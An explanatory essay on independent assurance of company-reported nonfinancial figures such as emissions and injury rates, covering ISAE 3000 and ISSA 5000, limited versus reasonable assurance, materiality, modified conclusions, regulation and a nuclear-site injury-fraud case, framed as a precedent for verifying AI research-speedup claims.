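# Third-party assurance of company-reported nonfinancial metrics as a precedent for checking AI research speedup claims

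## What it means to have a company's own figures assured

Companies publish many nonfinancial figures about themselves. A cement maker reports the carbon dioxide its kilns emitted last year, a builder reports injuries per million hours worked, and AI developers have begun to report how much AI speeds up their own research. Outsiders cannot see the meters, logbooks and judgment calls behind these figures. The company decides what to count, does the counting, and usually benefits if the result looks good.

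Assurance is the accounting profession's way of dealing with this problem. An independent party, the assurer, gathers evidence on a company's statement and publishes a conclusion for outside readers. (Professional standards call the assurer the "practitioner" and the readers the "intended users".) The most familiar case is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international rules for this work, classes the audit as a subset of assurance in its *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025). Other assurance covers anything else a company might state about itself, including its emissions and its accident record.

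### The parts of an engagement

According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), an engagement counts as assurance only if it has five elements: a relationship among three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report. An imaginary cement maker might report 1.98 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for the year.

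The three parties are the cement maker, the assurer and the readers, who might include a bank whose loan to the company gets cheaper as emissions fall. At least some readers must be outsiders, because work that only management will read counts as advice rather than assurance. Management is responsible for the figure and usually also hires the assurer. Accountants call it an attestation engagement when the company measures and the assurer checks, and a direct engagement when the assurer also does the measuring. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), the general standard known as ISAE 3000 (Revised), allows both but is written with attestation in mind.

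The subject matter is the carbon dioxide, and the 1.98 million tonnes is information about it. The assurer's conclusion concerns that information. Subject matter is appropriate only if people can identify it and measure it consistently. Carbon dioxide qualifies even without an instrument in the chimney, because people can calculate the amount closely enough from the fuel burned and limestone heated.

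Criteria are the written rules by which the company defines and measures the figure. For the cement maker, they specify which plants and gases to count and which factors convert a tonne of coal into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely adopted set of emissions accounting rules. Suppose the cement maker owns 40% of a plant that another firm runs. The Protocol lets a company count emissions by its share of ownership, which includes 40% of the plant's emissions, or by control, which includes none. The company could therefore publish either total and be correct. ISSA 5000, the IAASB's new standard for sustainability figures, states that different criteria can give different outcomes for the same matter (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*, 2025). An assurer therefore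 concludes only that a figure follows the named criteria.

The assurer then gathers evidence. ISSA 5000 names seven types of procedure, and the cement maker's assurer could use all of them. The assurer asks the plant manager how the site records its coal deliveries (inquiry), reads the invoices (inspection) and watches a lorry cross the weighbridge (observation). The coal supplier confirms in writing what it sold (confirmation). The assurer redoes the multiplication of fuel by conversion factor (recalculation), repeats the company's monthly check of its meters (reperformance), and compares emissions per tonne of cement with last year's ratio to see whether anything looks odd (analytical procedures). The assurer may not design the work to favour evidence that supports the company's figures over evidence that contradicts them. When the company produced a record, the assurer has to consider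 whether it is accurate and complete before relying on it. Management agrees in the engagement contract to hand over all the relevant information it knows of and to give unrestricted access to any staff the assurer wants to question.

The written report identifies what the assurer examined and the criteria used, and states a conclusion at one of two levels, limited or reasonable assurance. The assurer may examine only the carbon figure, in which case the water and injury figures in the same document are still unassured, and a reader who skips the scope paragraph can easily miss this.

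### Five tests for criteria

Much of the difficulty in assuring an unfamiliar kind of figure comes from the criteria. Both ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 require an assurer to apply the same five tests to the criteria before accepting the work.

| Test | What suitable criteria do | A figure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps readers decide something | A cement maker's emissions per employee, when kilns rather than staff do the burning |
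| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could reasonably change readers' decisions | An injury rate that omits the contractors who do the most dangerous work |
| Reliability | Let different people measure the same thing and get reasonably consistent results | A count of "serious near misses" with no definition of "serious" |
| Neutrality | Keep the result free from bias | A cut in emissions against a base year that management picks afresh each year to flatter the trend |
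| Understandability | Give readers a result they can follow | A "sustainability score" of 74, blended from eleven measures with no explanation of the weights |

The assurer judges how much weight to give each test in a given engagement. Reliability tends to be the hard test to meet for a new kind of measure. The Journal of Accountancy, a magazine for American accountants, once illustrated how widely assurance can apply with the example of a resort town that wants to advertise 300 days of sunny weather in the past year. Nobody is responsible for the weather, but the town's chamber of commerce can make the claim and have someone check it, provided the chamber has a reasonable basis for it. The check can only work once somebody has defined how many hours of sun make a sunny day and where in town to measure them.

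A figure can be quite uncertain and still pass assurance. Under ISSA 5000, the assurer considers whether the criteria address the uncertainty, in particular whether they require the company to disclose its nature and extent alongside the figure. An estimate is therefore more likely to pass if the company publishes its range and main assumptions than if it publishes only a single number. But disclosure cannot fix a definition so loose that two competent people would measure different things.

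The assurer also has to examine criteria more closely when the company wrote them itself. Criteria set in law, or by a recognised organisation after open consultation, are presumed suitable unless something suggests otherwise, but a company's own criteria get no such presumption. The IAASB guide suggests that the assurer ask management why it needed its own criteria, how it developed them, and whether it worked out who the readers are and what they need. Companies are allowed to write their own criteria, and for a novel measure there may be no others, but the company has an interest in the result.

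Readers must also have access to the criteria. A company can cite a public framework or print its own rules in the report, and it should state which version it applied. A few criteria don't need to be printed because everyone already knows them; the standard's example is measuring time in hours and minutes.

### When an error is material

Assurers look for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large or important enough to change what the intended readers decide. They do not promise that a figure is exact. A misstatement is any difference, accidental or fraudulent, between what the company reported and what it should have reported under the criteria. This includes omitting or obscuring information.

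To set a materiality threshold for a number, the assurer usually starts from a percentage of it, though ISSA 5000 doesn't prescribe one. If the cement maker's assurer chooses 5% of the reported 1.98 million tonnes, the threshold is 99,000 tonnes. Suppose the assurer then finds three understatements: 45,000 tonnes from a faulty fuel meter, 35,000 from an outdated conversion factor and 25,000 from a small kiln that the company forgot. Each is well under the threshold, but together they total 105,000 tonnes, which exceeds it. Because errors can add up like this and some go undetected, the assurer plans the detailed work around a lower figure, perhaps 70,000 tonnes, which the standards call performance materiality.

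Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. If a carbon tax applied to companies emitting more than 2 million tonnes, an error of little more than 1% would be material, because including the forgotten kiln alone would raise the total to 2.005 million. ISSA 5000 includes a tax threshold among its examples, and under the standard, the assurer should also consider whether management is under pressure to hit a target. Readers will also tolerate a larger error in the tonnage of harmless waste a company recycles than in a figure about food or drug safety.

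Materiality depends on what readers need, so it does not change with how thoroughly the assurer checks the figures. In a limited engagement, the lighter form, an assurer searches less thoroughly for a 99,000-tonne error but must still treat it as material. The standard also assumes that readers know something about the subject, study the information with reasonable care and understand that the measurement is uncertain.

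The threshold for acceptable error can be hard to set when a figure has no established users, because someone must first specify which decisions depend on it. A number that triggers a safety precaution calls for a different tolerance than the same number used as a talking point.

### The duty to refuse

An assurer has to decline an engagement if the criteria are unsuitable and the company cannot or will not fix them. This rule follows from the definition of a misstatement as a difference between the reported figure and the figure the criteria would give. Without usable criteria, the assurer has no second figure to compare with the reported one, so it can neither find a misstatement nor rule one out, and any conclusion would be only the assurer's own impression.

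American rules set the same requirement. *AT Section 9101*, an interpretation from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, cites the rule that a practitioner may take on the work only if they have reason to believe that suitable and available criteria exist for evaluating the subject matter.

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, even though limited assurance is less thorough. The same is true of a subject matter that nobody can measure consistently. A company that has already agreed to reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because evidence is missing. If the company proposes limits on the assurer's work so tight that the assurer expects to be unable to reach any conclusion, the assurer must decline at the outset.

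The one exception is work required by law. The IAASB guide gives the example of a public-sector auditor who must examine a public body's figures even though the body's systems are too undeveloped to support them. The auditor does the work but may not claim in the report that it meets the standard.

If the defect comes to light only after work has begun, ISAE 3000 directs the assurer to consider withdrawing. An assurer who stays on must publish one of three modified conclusions. A qualified conclusion accepts the figure with a stated exception, an adverse conclusion rejects it, and a disclaimer states that the assurer cannot reach a conclusion.

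A company with some good figures and some bad ones can ask for assurance on the good ones alone. ISSA 5000 permits this within limits, since a company's systems for different topics mature at different speeds. But the scope may mislead readers if it includes the flattering figures and leaves out the unflattering ones, or if it omits something easy to measure without a good reason. An engagement with such a scope lacks what the standards call a rational purpose, and the assurer should refuse it. Under the standard, an assurer in doubt can consider whether management uses the figure to run the business. If it does not, the assurer may wonder why the company is reporting it.

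### Certification, consulting and product testing

Several other services look like assurance from a distance, and companies do not always take care to keep them apart in their publicity.

In certification, a body examines whether an organisation, process or product meets a set standard. If it does, the body usually issues a certificate and lets the owner display a mark for some period. Under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, a certifier checks whether a plant has a working system for managing its environmental effects. The certificate does not establish whether the plant's published tonnage is right. An assurer can also examine systems, reporting on whether a company's controls are well designed and actually operate. But assurance produces a reasoned conclusion on a particular statement for a particular date or period, and a reader has to read that conclusion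 to learn what the assurer found.

Consultants work for the company, and may help it build a method for counting emissions or carry out a "readiness assessment" that tells management whether an assurer would accept the job. The IAASB considers this work valuable but doesn't count it as assurance, because there is normally no outside reader and often too little evidence for a conclusion. It can also cause a problem later, because a firm that helped prepare the figures would be reviewing its own work if it then gave assurance on them.

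In product testing, a laboratory takes its own measurements, such as how much fuel a car burns on a test stand. The result holds for the sample tested, under those conditions. An assurer mostly examines a claim that a company has already made about its operations over a whole year. One engagement can involve both. If the cement maker sends its coal to a laboratory to find the carbon content, the assurer can use the result as evidence after considering the laboratory's competence and objectivity.

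Agreed-upon procedures resemble assurance even more closely. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports the result of each without drawing an overall conclusion. A company whose records are too poor for assurance may start with this service. The IAASB doesn't classify it as assurance, but American accountants classify it as "attestation", along with the two assurance services, so an American report can be labeled "attestation" even if the practitioner reached no overall conclusion.

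### The standards and the people who use them

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The IAASB issued it in December 2013, and it applies to reports dated on or after December 15, 2015. A companion standard, ISAE 3410, covers greenhouse gas statements.

ISSA 5000, the newest of these standards, dates from November 2024. It applies to all sustainability information, covering environmental, social and governance matters, at both levels of assurance but only in attestation engagements. It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, or for information as at a specific date on or after that day, so the first year it covers for a company that reports by calendar year is 2027. Assurers may adopt it earlier. ISAE 3410 is due to be withdrawn when ISSA 5000 takes effect, while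 ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects. Under the IAASB guide, a company cannot classify whatever topic it likes as a sustainability matter, so a figure on the speed of AI research would most naturally fall under ISAE 3000.

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the attestation standards. The current set began with SSAE No. 18, which applies to reports dated on or after May 1, 2017. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*, ISAE 3000 (Revised) was the basis for three of its main sections, so the two systems share most of their concepts. However, Americans call a reasonable assurance engagement an "examination" and a limited one a "review". Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that an accountant follows a section of common concepts, a section for the type of service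 and, where one exists, a section for the particular subject. The standards may soon change, as the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) invited comments until June 30, 2026 on proposed new ones, including one for sustainability information.

None of the IAASB's standards makes assurance compulsory. Each country decides whether companies must obtain it and who may provide it. The IAASB describes ISSA 5000 as "profession agnostic", and an engineering or environmental consultancy may use it as freely as an accounting firm if it meets the same kind of ethics and quality requirements. Its staff must follow the international ethics code for accountants, which includes rules on independence, or rules at least as demanding, and the firm must run a quality management system of equivalent rigour. ISAE 3000 also lets a competent practitioner who is not an accountant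 claim compliance on similar terms.

The person in charge needs skill in planning, gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. Few people have both. Accountants are more likely to lack the subject knowledge, while engineers are more likely to lack the assurance training. Either may bring in outside experts after considering their competence and objectivity and agreeing on what they will do, but the assurer who signs the report remains responsible for all of it.

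## Choosing between limited and reasonable assurance

Sometimes a law sets how thoroughly the assurer must check the company's metrics. Otherwise, the company and the assurer agree on this in their contract before the work starts, often by following what similar companies do.

The international standards define limited and reasonable assurance by how much engagement risk remains after the work is done. Engagement risk is the risk that the assurer gives a clean conclusion on a figure that is materially wrong. The assurer reduces this risk to an acceptably low level in a reasonable assurance engagement and accepts more of it in a limited one.

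The standards attach no percentage to either level, but *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025) divides engagement risk into three parts: the chance that a figure goes materially wrong, the chance that the company's controls miss the error, and the chance that the assurer misses it too. Auditing textbooks often multiply them. Suppose, for illustration, that a figure has a 40% chance of going wrong and the company's controls miss half of such errors. The assurer then faces a 20% chance that the figure is wrong. The remaining risk is 5% if the assurer misses a quarter of those errors and 15% if it misses three quarters. The assurer has no direct influence over the first two parts, so it can reduce the total only by doing more or better work.

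Even reasonable assurance does not provide certainty, because assurers test only some of the records, most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and clever or senior people can get around controls.

Limited assurance also has a minimum level. The work must be "meaningful", or likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The IAASB guide describes limited assurance as a range from just above that level to just below reasonable assurance, and confirms that no set amount of detailed testing is required. Two assurers can therefore publish the same limited conclusion after very different amounts of work, and a buyer who orders only "limited assurance" leaves most of that work unspecified.

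### The work at each depth

ISSA 5000 prints many of its requirements in two columns, one for each depth.

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what could be wrong | For each disclosure as a whole | For each assertion within a disclosure |
| Understanding controls | By asking staff, and by learning the results of the company's own risk reviews | By asking and by other means, and by judging whether those reviews suit the company |
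| Testing controls | Only if the assurer plans to rely on them | Also required where direct checks of the data cannot give enough evidence |
| Managers overriding controls | No specific procedure | Always treated as a high fraud risk, with tests of late adjustments |
| Samples and site visits | May involve fewer items and fewer sites | Larger samples and more sites where the risk calls for them |
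| Analytical checks | May test only whether a trend or ratio points the expected way | Must be precise enough to reveal a possible material error |
| Odd results | Ask management, then consider whether to do more | Ask management, get evidence for the answer, and do more as needed |
| Estimates | Evaluate the method and whether the company applied it consistently | Test the method, assumptions and data, or build a separate estimate, or use later events |

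An assertion is one of the claims a company implies when it publishes a figure. For example, a building firm that reports an injury rate implies that the injuries it counted really happened, that they happened to workers it is responsible for, and that it left none out. It also implies that it classified each case correctly, put it in the right year, presented the result clearly and counted the same way as last year.

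Separating these claims matters because the tests for them can run in opposite directions. The assurer checks that the counted injuries happened by starting from the firm's injury register and looking for a medical record behind each entry. To check that none are missing, the assurer has to start from the medical records and look for each case in the register, because checking the register's entries will never reveal an injury that was left out. A careful assurer doing limited work will also think in terms of assertions, but the standard doesn't require it.

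The two depths also differ in how the assurer examines controls. Suppose the firm's safety manager compares the clinic's visits with the injury register every month. At the limited depth, the assurer can simply ask the manager about this. At the reasonable depth, an assurer who identifies the comparison as a relevant control must also judge whether it could catch a missing injury and confirm, by some means other than asking, that the firm uses it. At either depth, an assurer who wants to rely on the control must test how consistently the manager did it during the year. If the control has not changed, the assurer can use test results from earlier years and retest it at least every third engagement, unless it guards against one of the most serious risks. Finding no errors in the injury register doesn't count as evidence that the control works.

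A manager can also tell a clerk to reclassify an injury. ISSA 5000 treats this risk as present in every company, whatever its managers' reputation. For reasonable assurance, the assurer must respond by testing adjustments that management made while compiling the report and asking the staff who compiled it whether they know of anything unusual. Limited assurance still requires the assurer to consider fraud, but the standard doesn't prescribe either of these steps.

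For claims about AI research, the choice of depth may matter most when checking estimates. Suppose the building firm's subcontractors keep no timesheets, so the firm estimates their hours from the value of their contracts. An assurer doing limited work evaluates whether this method is appropriate, whether the firm applied it consistently and whether any changes to it make sense, and then considers whether to do anything else. An assurer doing reasonable work must also do at least one of three things. The first is to test the assumptions and data behind the estimate, such as how many hours of labour a given contract value buys. The second is to produce a separate estimate, or a range that includes only amounts the evidence supports. The third is to use later events, such as timesheets turning up before the assurer signs the report.

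A claimed research speedup depends on how fast the work would have gone without AI, which has to be estimated because nobody observed it. Under limited assurance, an assurer could stop after finding that the estimation method is sensible and consistently applied. That could leave the assumptions largely untested, even though they may account for most of the claimed speedup.

In a limited assurance engagement, an assurer who learns of something that suggests a material misstatement must investigate further until they can conclude either that the figure is probably not materially wrong or that it is. ISSA 5000 gives the example of an assurer who notices on a site visit a source of emissions that seems to be missing from the company's total. The assurer may not write "nothing has come to our attention" and leave the question open. But the rule only helps if the assurer finds something suspicious,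 which is less likely when the work is shallow.

### One injury rate, checked twice

All the numbers in this example are invented. The building firm reports 40 recordable injuries in 10 million hours of work. Under American safety rules, a recordable injury is broadly one that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. The usual formula is:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

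The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. For this firm it is 40 × 200,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.80.

An assurer engaged for limited assurance first checks the reported hours against the headcount. The firm employs the equivalent of 5,000 full-time workers, who at 2,000 hours each would work 10 million hours, which matches the report. The assurer then recalculates the rate, asks the safety manager how sites report injuries and visits one site. Last year's rate was 0.84, and a slight fall seems plausible because the firm has just bought better scaffolding. The assurer finds nothing odd and gives a clean limited assurance conclusion.

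Another assurer, hired to give reasonable assurance, does the same checks but also checks whether an injury could go unreported. The site clinics logged 1,200 visits during the year. The assurer picks 300 at random and looks for each one in the injury register. Two of the patients needed stitches, and neither is in the register.

ISSA 5000 requires an assurer who samples in this way to project the errors onto the whole population. Two missing cases in a quarter of the log suggest about eight in the whole log. If the assurer has set materiality at 5% of the rate, the firm can miss only two cases before the error is material, so the assurer asks the firm to check the other 900 visits. The firm finds four more missing cases. The assurer checks the firm's search and is satisfied that six injuries are missing in total. The correct rate is 46 × 200,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.92, so the published rate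 was about 13% too low.

The first assurer took reasonable care. Its headcount check was a good test of the hours, which were right. The error was in the injuries, which the assurer tested only by comparison with last year, and that comparison was too imprecise to reveal it. If injuries happen more or less independently, a firm that expects 46 a year will often have about seven more or fewer by chance, so no analytical check on the yearly total could have distinguished six hidden injuries from a slightly better year.

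Sample size also matters. With six missing cases among 1,200 visits, a random sample of 60 has about a 73% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 still has about an 18% chance of missing all six, which an assurer aiming for reasonable assurance might consider too high. Because rare errors are hard to find by sampling, an assurer may do better to check every visit coded as a wound or fracture.

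The limited conclusion in this example was true, even though the rate was wrong. Nothing had come to the assurer's attention.

### How the assurer words a clean conclusion

Limited and reasonable assurance reports are worded differently because the work behind them supports different claims. *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), published by IAASB staff, includes models of both. The limited assurance report says that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that" the company's report "is not fairly presented, in all material respects". The reasonable assurance report says that "In our opinion" the company's report "is fairly presented, in all material respects". The headings label the first statement a "conclusion" and the second an "opinion".

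An assurer concludes that figures are "fairly presented" only when the criteria call for it. Some reporting frameworks require companies to go beyond the specific rules when readers need more information for a fair picture. Others only require companies to follow the rules, so the assurer concludes that the company "prepared" the figures in accordance with them. A company can follow such rules and still leave readers with a false impression. If the assurer thinks this has happened, they must raise it with management and decide whether and how to mention it in the report.

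A limited assurance report must state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. It must also summarise the procedures, because readers can only understand a limited conclusion if they know what the assurer did. A reasonable assurance report does not need this summary. ISSA 5000 acknowledges that the limited report may therefore look as if it describes more work than the reasonable one. Readers already confuse the two levels easily, and a long list of procedures can add to the confusion.

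The summary of work is the part of a limited assurance report to read closely. It should show whether the assurer inspected original records or only talked to managers, how many sites it visited, and whether any test could have found something the company left out. The assurer may also list procedures that a reasonable assurance engagement would normally have included but this one did not, which is even more useful.

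In either kind of report, the assurer can include an "emphasis of matter" paragraph to direct readers to something important that the company has already disclosed, such as a change in how it counts a metric. A separate section on inherent limitations may explain why a measurement is uncertain. Neither changes the conclusion, and under ISSA 5000, assurers should not use an emphasis paragraph in place of a modified conclusion.

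### Qualified and adverse conclusions, and disclaimers

When assurers find errors, they first ask the company to fix them. If the building firm corrects its rate to 0.92, the assurer can give a clean opinion, and readers may never learn that the first draft reported 0.80. If problems remain, the assurer issues a modified conclusion. The type depends on whether the figures are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the report the problem affects.

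| | Material, but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The assurer could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular parts of the information, affects a large share of it, or concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. Whether a problem is pervasive therefore depends partly on how much the engagement covers. In a sustainability report with 60 figures, a materially wrong injury rate might lead to a qualified conclusion that accepts the other 59. If the engagement covers only the injury rate, an adverse conclusion is more likely because there are no other figures to accept.

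In the IAASB model for a qualified opinion, the assurer gives a positive view of the report "except for the possible effect of the matter described" in the next section. The effect is only "possible" because, in this example, the assurer could not get enough evidence to know whether the figure is wrong. When the assurer knows it is wrong, the exception is for "the effect" of the matter. Readers can therefore tell whether the assurer found an error or only a gap in the evidence.

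In the model adverse conclusion, the assurer states that, because of the significance of the problem, the report "is not prepared in accordance with" the relevant law. The wording is just as firm in a limited assurance engagement, because the assurer has positive evidence that the report is wrong.

In a disclaimer, the assurer writes that "we do not express a conclusion". The model report for a disclaimer begins "We were engaged to conduct", whereas the other model reports begin "We have conducted". It also leaves out the usual summary of work. Including that summary could make a disclaimer look like partial approval.

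Evidence may be missing because management refused access, or for innocent reasons, such as a flood that destroyed the clinic logs or an event that the assurer needed to observe but that happened before they were hired. The assurer can avoid modifying the conclusion by getting the evidence from another source, such as insurance claims instead of clinic logs. But if management will not confirm in writing that it has fulfilled its responsibility for the figures and handed over all the relevant information, ISSA 5000 requires the assurer to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

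Even when a company has a good reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through, the assurer must not disregard evidence gathered before the change, such as six injuries it found missing from the company's count.

### American terms and agreed-upon procedures

American engagements follow the same logic as the international wording. In an examination, which is equivalent to reasonable assurance, the accountant gives an opinion. In a review, which is equivalent to limited assurance, the accountant reports whether they are aware of any material changes the figure needs.

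Agreed-upon procedures produce only a list of findings. For the building firm, the accountant might report that the hours in eleven of the twelve monthly site reports matched the payroll, while March differed by 4,200 hours. The accountant might also report tracing 50 clinic visits to the injury register and finding one missing. The accountant gives no opinion on whether the injury rate is right or whether checking 50 visits was enough.

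The procedures have to be specific enough that two accountants would carry them out in the same way and report the same result, as with "Compare the March hours with payroll." A procedure such as "Check that the hours are reasonable" is not acceptable because it requires the accountant to make a judgment, which the report is not supposed to contain.

Agreed-upon procedures suit readers who can judge the findings for themselves. A bank with its own safety engineers may prefer specific findings about the injury records to a general statement that the accountant noticed no problems. Members of the public usually cannot tell whether the list of checks omits an important one, and the company has an incentive to choose checks it expects to pass. A press release that describes agreed-upon procedures as "independent verification" overstates the accountant's work.

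### What the law requires

The law often sets the level of assurance for sustainability figures. The European Union has now settled on limited assurance. Its 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive started companies at that level and provided for a later move to reasonable assurance. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), on EUR-Lex, removed the requirement to introduce reasonable assurance standards, according to To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules*.

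The EU dropped the planned step up from limited to reasonable assurance mainly to reduce the burden on companies. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* says the whole law is meant to simplify companies' obligations to make the EU more competitive. When the European Commission proposed the change in February 2025, it said that dropping the step up would spare companies a future rise in assurance costs. The law's preamble on EUR-Lex also says companies had raised concerns about the assurance providers' work and wanted more flexibility in how assurers deal with specific risks.

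The EU's common standard for limited assurance isn't due yet either. The directive's preamble postpones the Commission's deadline for adopting it from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027, and acknowledges that the lack of a shared standard is part of the problem for companies. Fewer companies will need to follow the standard, since Harneys' *Streamlining corporate sustainability* (2026) reports that mandatory reporting now applies only to those with over €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees. The directive appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 February 2026 and took effect twenty days later. Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I package published in OJ* (2026) explains that member states then have 12 months to put the reporting changes into national law, which sets their deadline in March 2027.

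California's SB 253, passed in 2023, schedules a move from limited to reasonable assurance. It applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Starting in 2026, the statute requires limited assurance on emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, and the requirement rises to reasonable assurance in 2030. Emissions from suppliers and customers are harder to measure, so the statute gives the state regulator more time to decide on limited assurance for those. The regulator has given companies leeway over the first reports.

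Australia phases in both the scope and the level of assurance. Under its auditing board's 2025 standard, a company's first mandatory climate report needs limited assurance on selected parts, including its direct emissions and those from purchased energy. The whole report needs limited assurance in the second and third years and reasonable assurance from the fourth. Companies get some practice before they need reasonable assurance, and the largest start first, which gives assurers time to train staff.

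India restricted the number of figures to be assured rather than the depth of assurance. In 2023, its securities regulator required reasonable assurance only for a core set of indicators from the sustainability report that large listed companies file. The requirement began with the 150 largest listed companies and was due to reach the largest 1,000 by the 2026–27 financial year. In 2025, however, the regulator weakened it by letting companies choose an "assessment" instead of assurance.

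The schedules in California, Australia and India date from 2023 to 2025. Given how abruptly the EU changed course, anyone who has to comply should check the regulator's current text before signing a contract.

### Stopping at limited assurance

The simplest argument for choosing limited assurance is that it costs less. For reasonable assurance, the provider has to assess separately each way a figure could be wrong, learn more about the company's controls, gather stronger evidence and often visit more sites. The company also has to pay for the time its staff spend finding documents and answering questions. The extra confidence may not be worth the cost for a figure that few people use.

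Supporters of limited assurance also point out that the data are often immature. Many companies have checked their financial records for decades but have only recently started to collect injury or emissions data systematically. If sites keep their records in different spreadsheets and nobody reconciles them, an expensive reasonable assurance engagement may end in a disclaimer because the records are so poor. A limited engagement can reveal some of the same weaknesses for less money and give the company time to fix them.

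A new topic and immature data systems are weaker reasons for choosing limited assurance than they seem, because ISSA 5000 includes both among the reasons an assurer may need more persuasive evidence. Errors are more likely under these conditions. Immature data can justify a few years of limited assurance while the company improves its systems, but that justification ends once the systems improve.

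The main argument against stopping at limited assurance is that it tends to miss certain kinds of errors. A company that wants to flatter itself is more likely to leave out awkward cases or choose generous assumptions than to invent something an outsider can easily disprove. An assurer who relies mostly on management's explanations and broad trends will struggle to notice such omissions or assumptions. ISSA 5000 acknowledges that the risk of missing fraud is higher in a limited engagement. If a company never has to go further, its controls may also never be seriously tested. That is the main drawback of the EU's decision, although companies there can still choose reasonable assurance.

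One engagement can give reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others, provided the report states which level applies to each. Reasonable assurance seems worth its cost when a serious decision depends on the figure, the company has a strong motive to distort it, and usable evidence exists. The building firm might choose reasonable assurance for an injury rate that determines whether it can bid for government contracts, and accept limited assurance for its office paper use. Proposals for graded assurance of AI developers involve the same choice, and a speedup figure that determines whether a developer must slow down is more like the injury rate.

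A buyer who can afford only limited assurance can still influence what the assurer tests. The standard sets no minimum amount of detailed testing, so the contract can name specific tests for the most likely errors. In the invented example, tracing the clinic log to the injury register would have found the missing cases under either level of assurance, and the first assurer could have done it for the cost of a few more days' work.

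## Environmental and safety figures that misled despite outside checks

Checking whether clinic visits appear in an injury register takes a few days. At three American nuclear plants, that check would probably have exposed dozens of misreported injuries before a contractor collected $2.5 million in bonuses for its safety record.

### Injury records tied to a bonus

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity producer owned by the US government, hired the construction contractor Shaw Group for work at the Sequoyah, Watts Bar and Browns Ferry plants and paid it a bonus for a low injury rate. The contractor's own safety manager, Walter Cardin, classified the injuries used to calculate that rate. According to Claims Journal's *Jail for TVA Safety Manager for Lying About Injuries* (2013), jurors heard evidence of more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones, torn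 ligaments and hernias, that he had not properly recorded.

Loose criteria can't explain this, because a broken bone is a recordable injury under any reading of the American rules. Cardin lied about how injuries had happened and how serious they were, and at his trial the medical records and the injured workers contradicted him. He denied misclassifying anything on purpose and denied knowing that the bonuses depended on his classifications. But investigators had found emails in which he discussed this link, and more information about it in his desk drawers.

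A federal grand jury charged the safety manager with eight counts of major fraud, and a trial jury convicted him in November 2012. The following April, a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013). World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* reports that Stone & Webster, the Shaw subsidiary that collected the bonuses, had reached a civil settlement in 2009 for about $6.2 million, roughly two and a half times what it had gained.

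TVA had paid the contractor based on the contractor's own figures, and TVA's inspector general investigated only afterwards. An assurer who recalculated the injury rate from the register would have confirmed it, because the arithmetic was correct. Asking the safety manager how he classified injuries would have misled the assurer, who needed evidence from the clinics and the workers instead.

An assurer who knows how a bonus works can also use it to decide where to look. Dividing $2.5 million by 80 injuries gives about $31,000 per injury, which is a strong motive to leave cases out and no motive to add any, so the assurer can spend most of the testing time on omissions. The assurer should also find out who else shares in the payment. If a whole crew loses money when one member reports a sprained back, that member may never go to the clinic, and then even the clinic log is incomplete.

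*Safety Metrics*, in the British health and safety magazine SHP, names under-reporting and misclassified severity as the main biases in injury rates, and concludes that using the rates for managers' incentives seems misguided. Companies that do so anyway should at least bar anyone whose employer or department earns the bonus from classifying injuries.

### Chance in small injury counts

An injury rate can mislead even when everyone records injuries honestly. Suppose a site with 250 full-time workers has 2 recordable injuries in 500,000 hours. Its rate under the usual formula is 0.8 per 200,000 hours, which a manager might compare favourably with another site's 1.2.

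But 2 is a very small count. If injuries happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the number in a year follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and one year's count is only weak evidence of the underlying rate. A standard 95% interval comes from asking which long-run averages are compatible with seeing 2:

- If the true average were 0.24 injuries a year, the site would see 2 or more only 2.5% of the time.
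- If the true average were 7.22 injuries a year, the site would see 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Multiplying both averages by 200,000/500,000 gives rates of about 0.1 and 2.9. The site's underlying rate could therefore be an eighth of the reported 0.8, or more than three times that figure.

A site that is twice as dangerous, with an underlying rate of 1.6, would average 4 injuries a year. But in nearly one year out of four, it will record 2 or fewer and report a rate of 0.8 or lower. Managers who earn a bonus for staying at or below 0.8 will sometimes collect it without having made the site safer or hidden any injuries.

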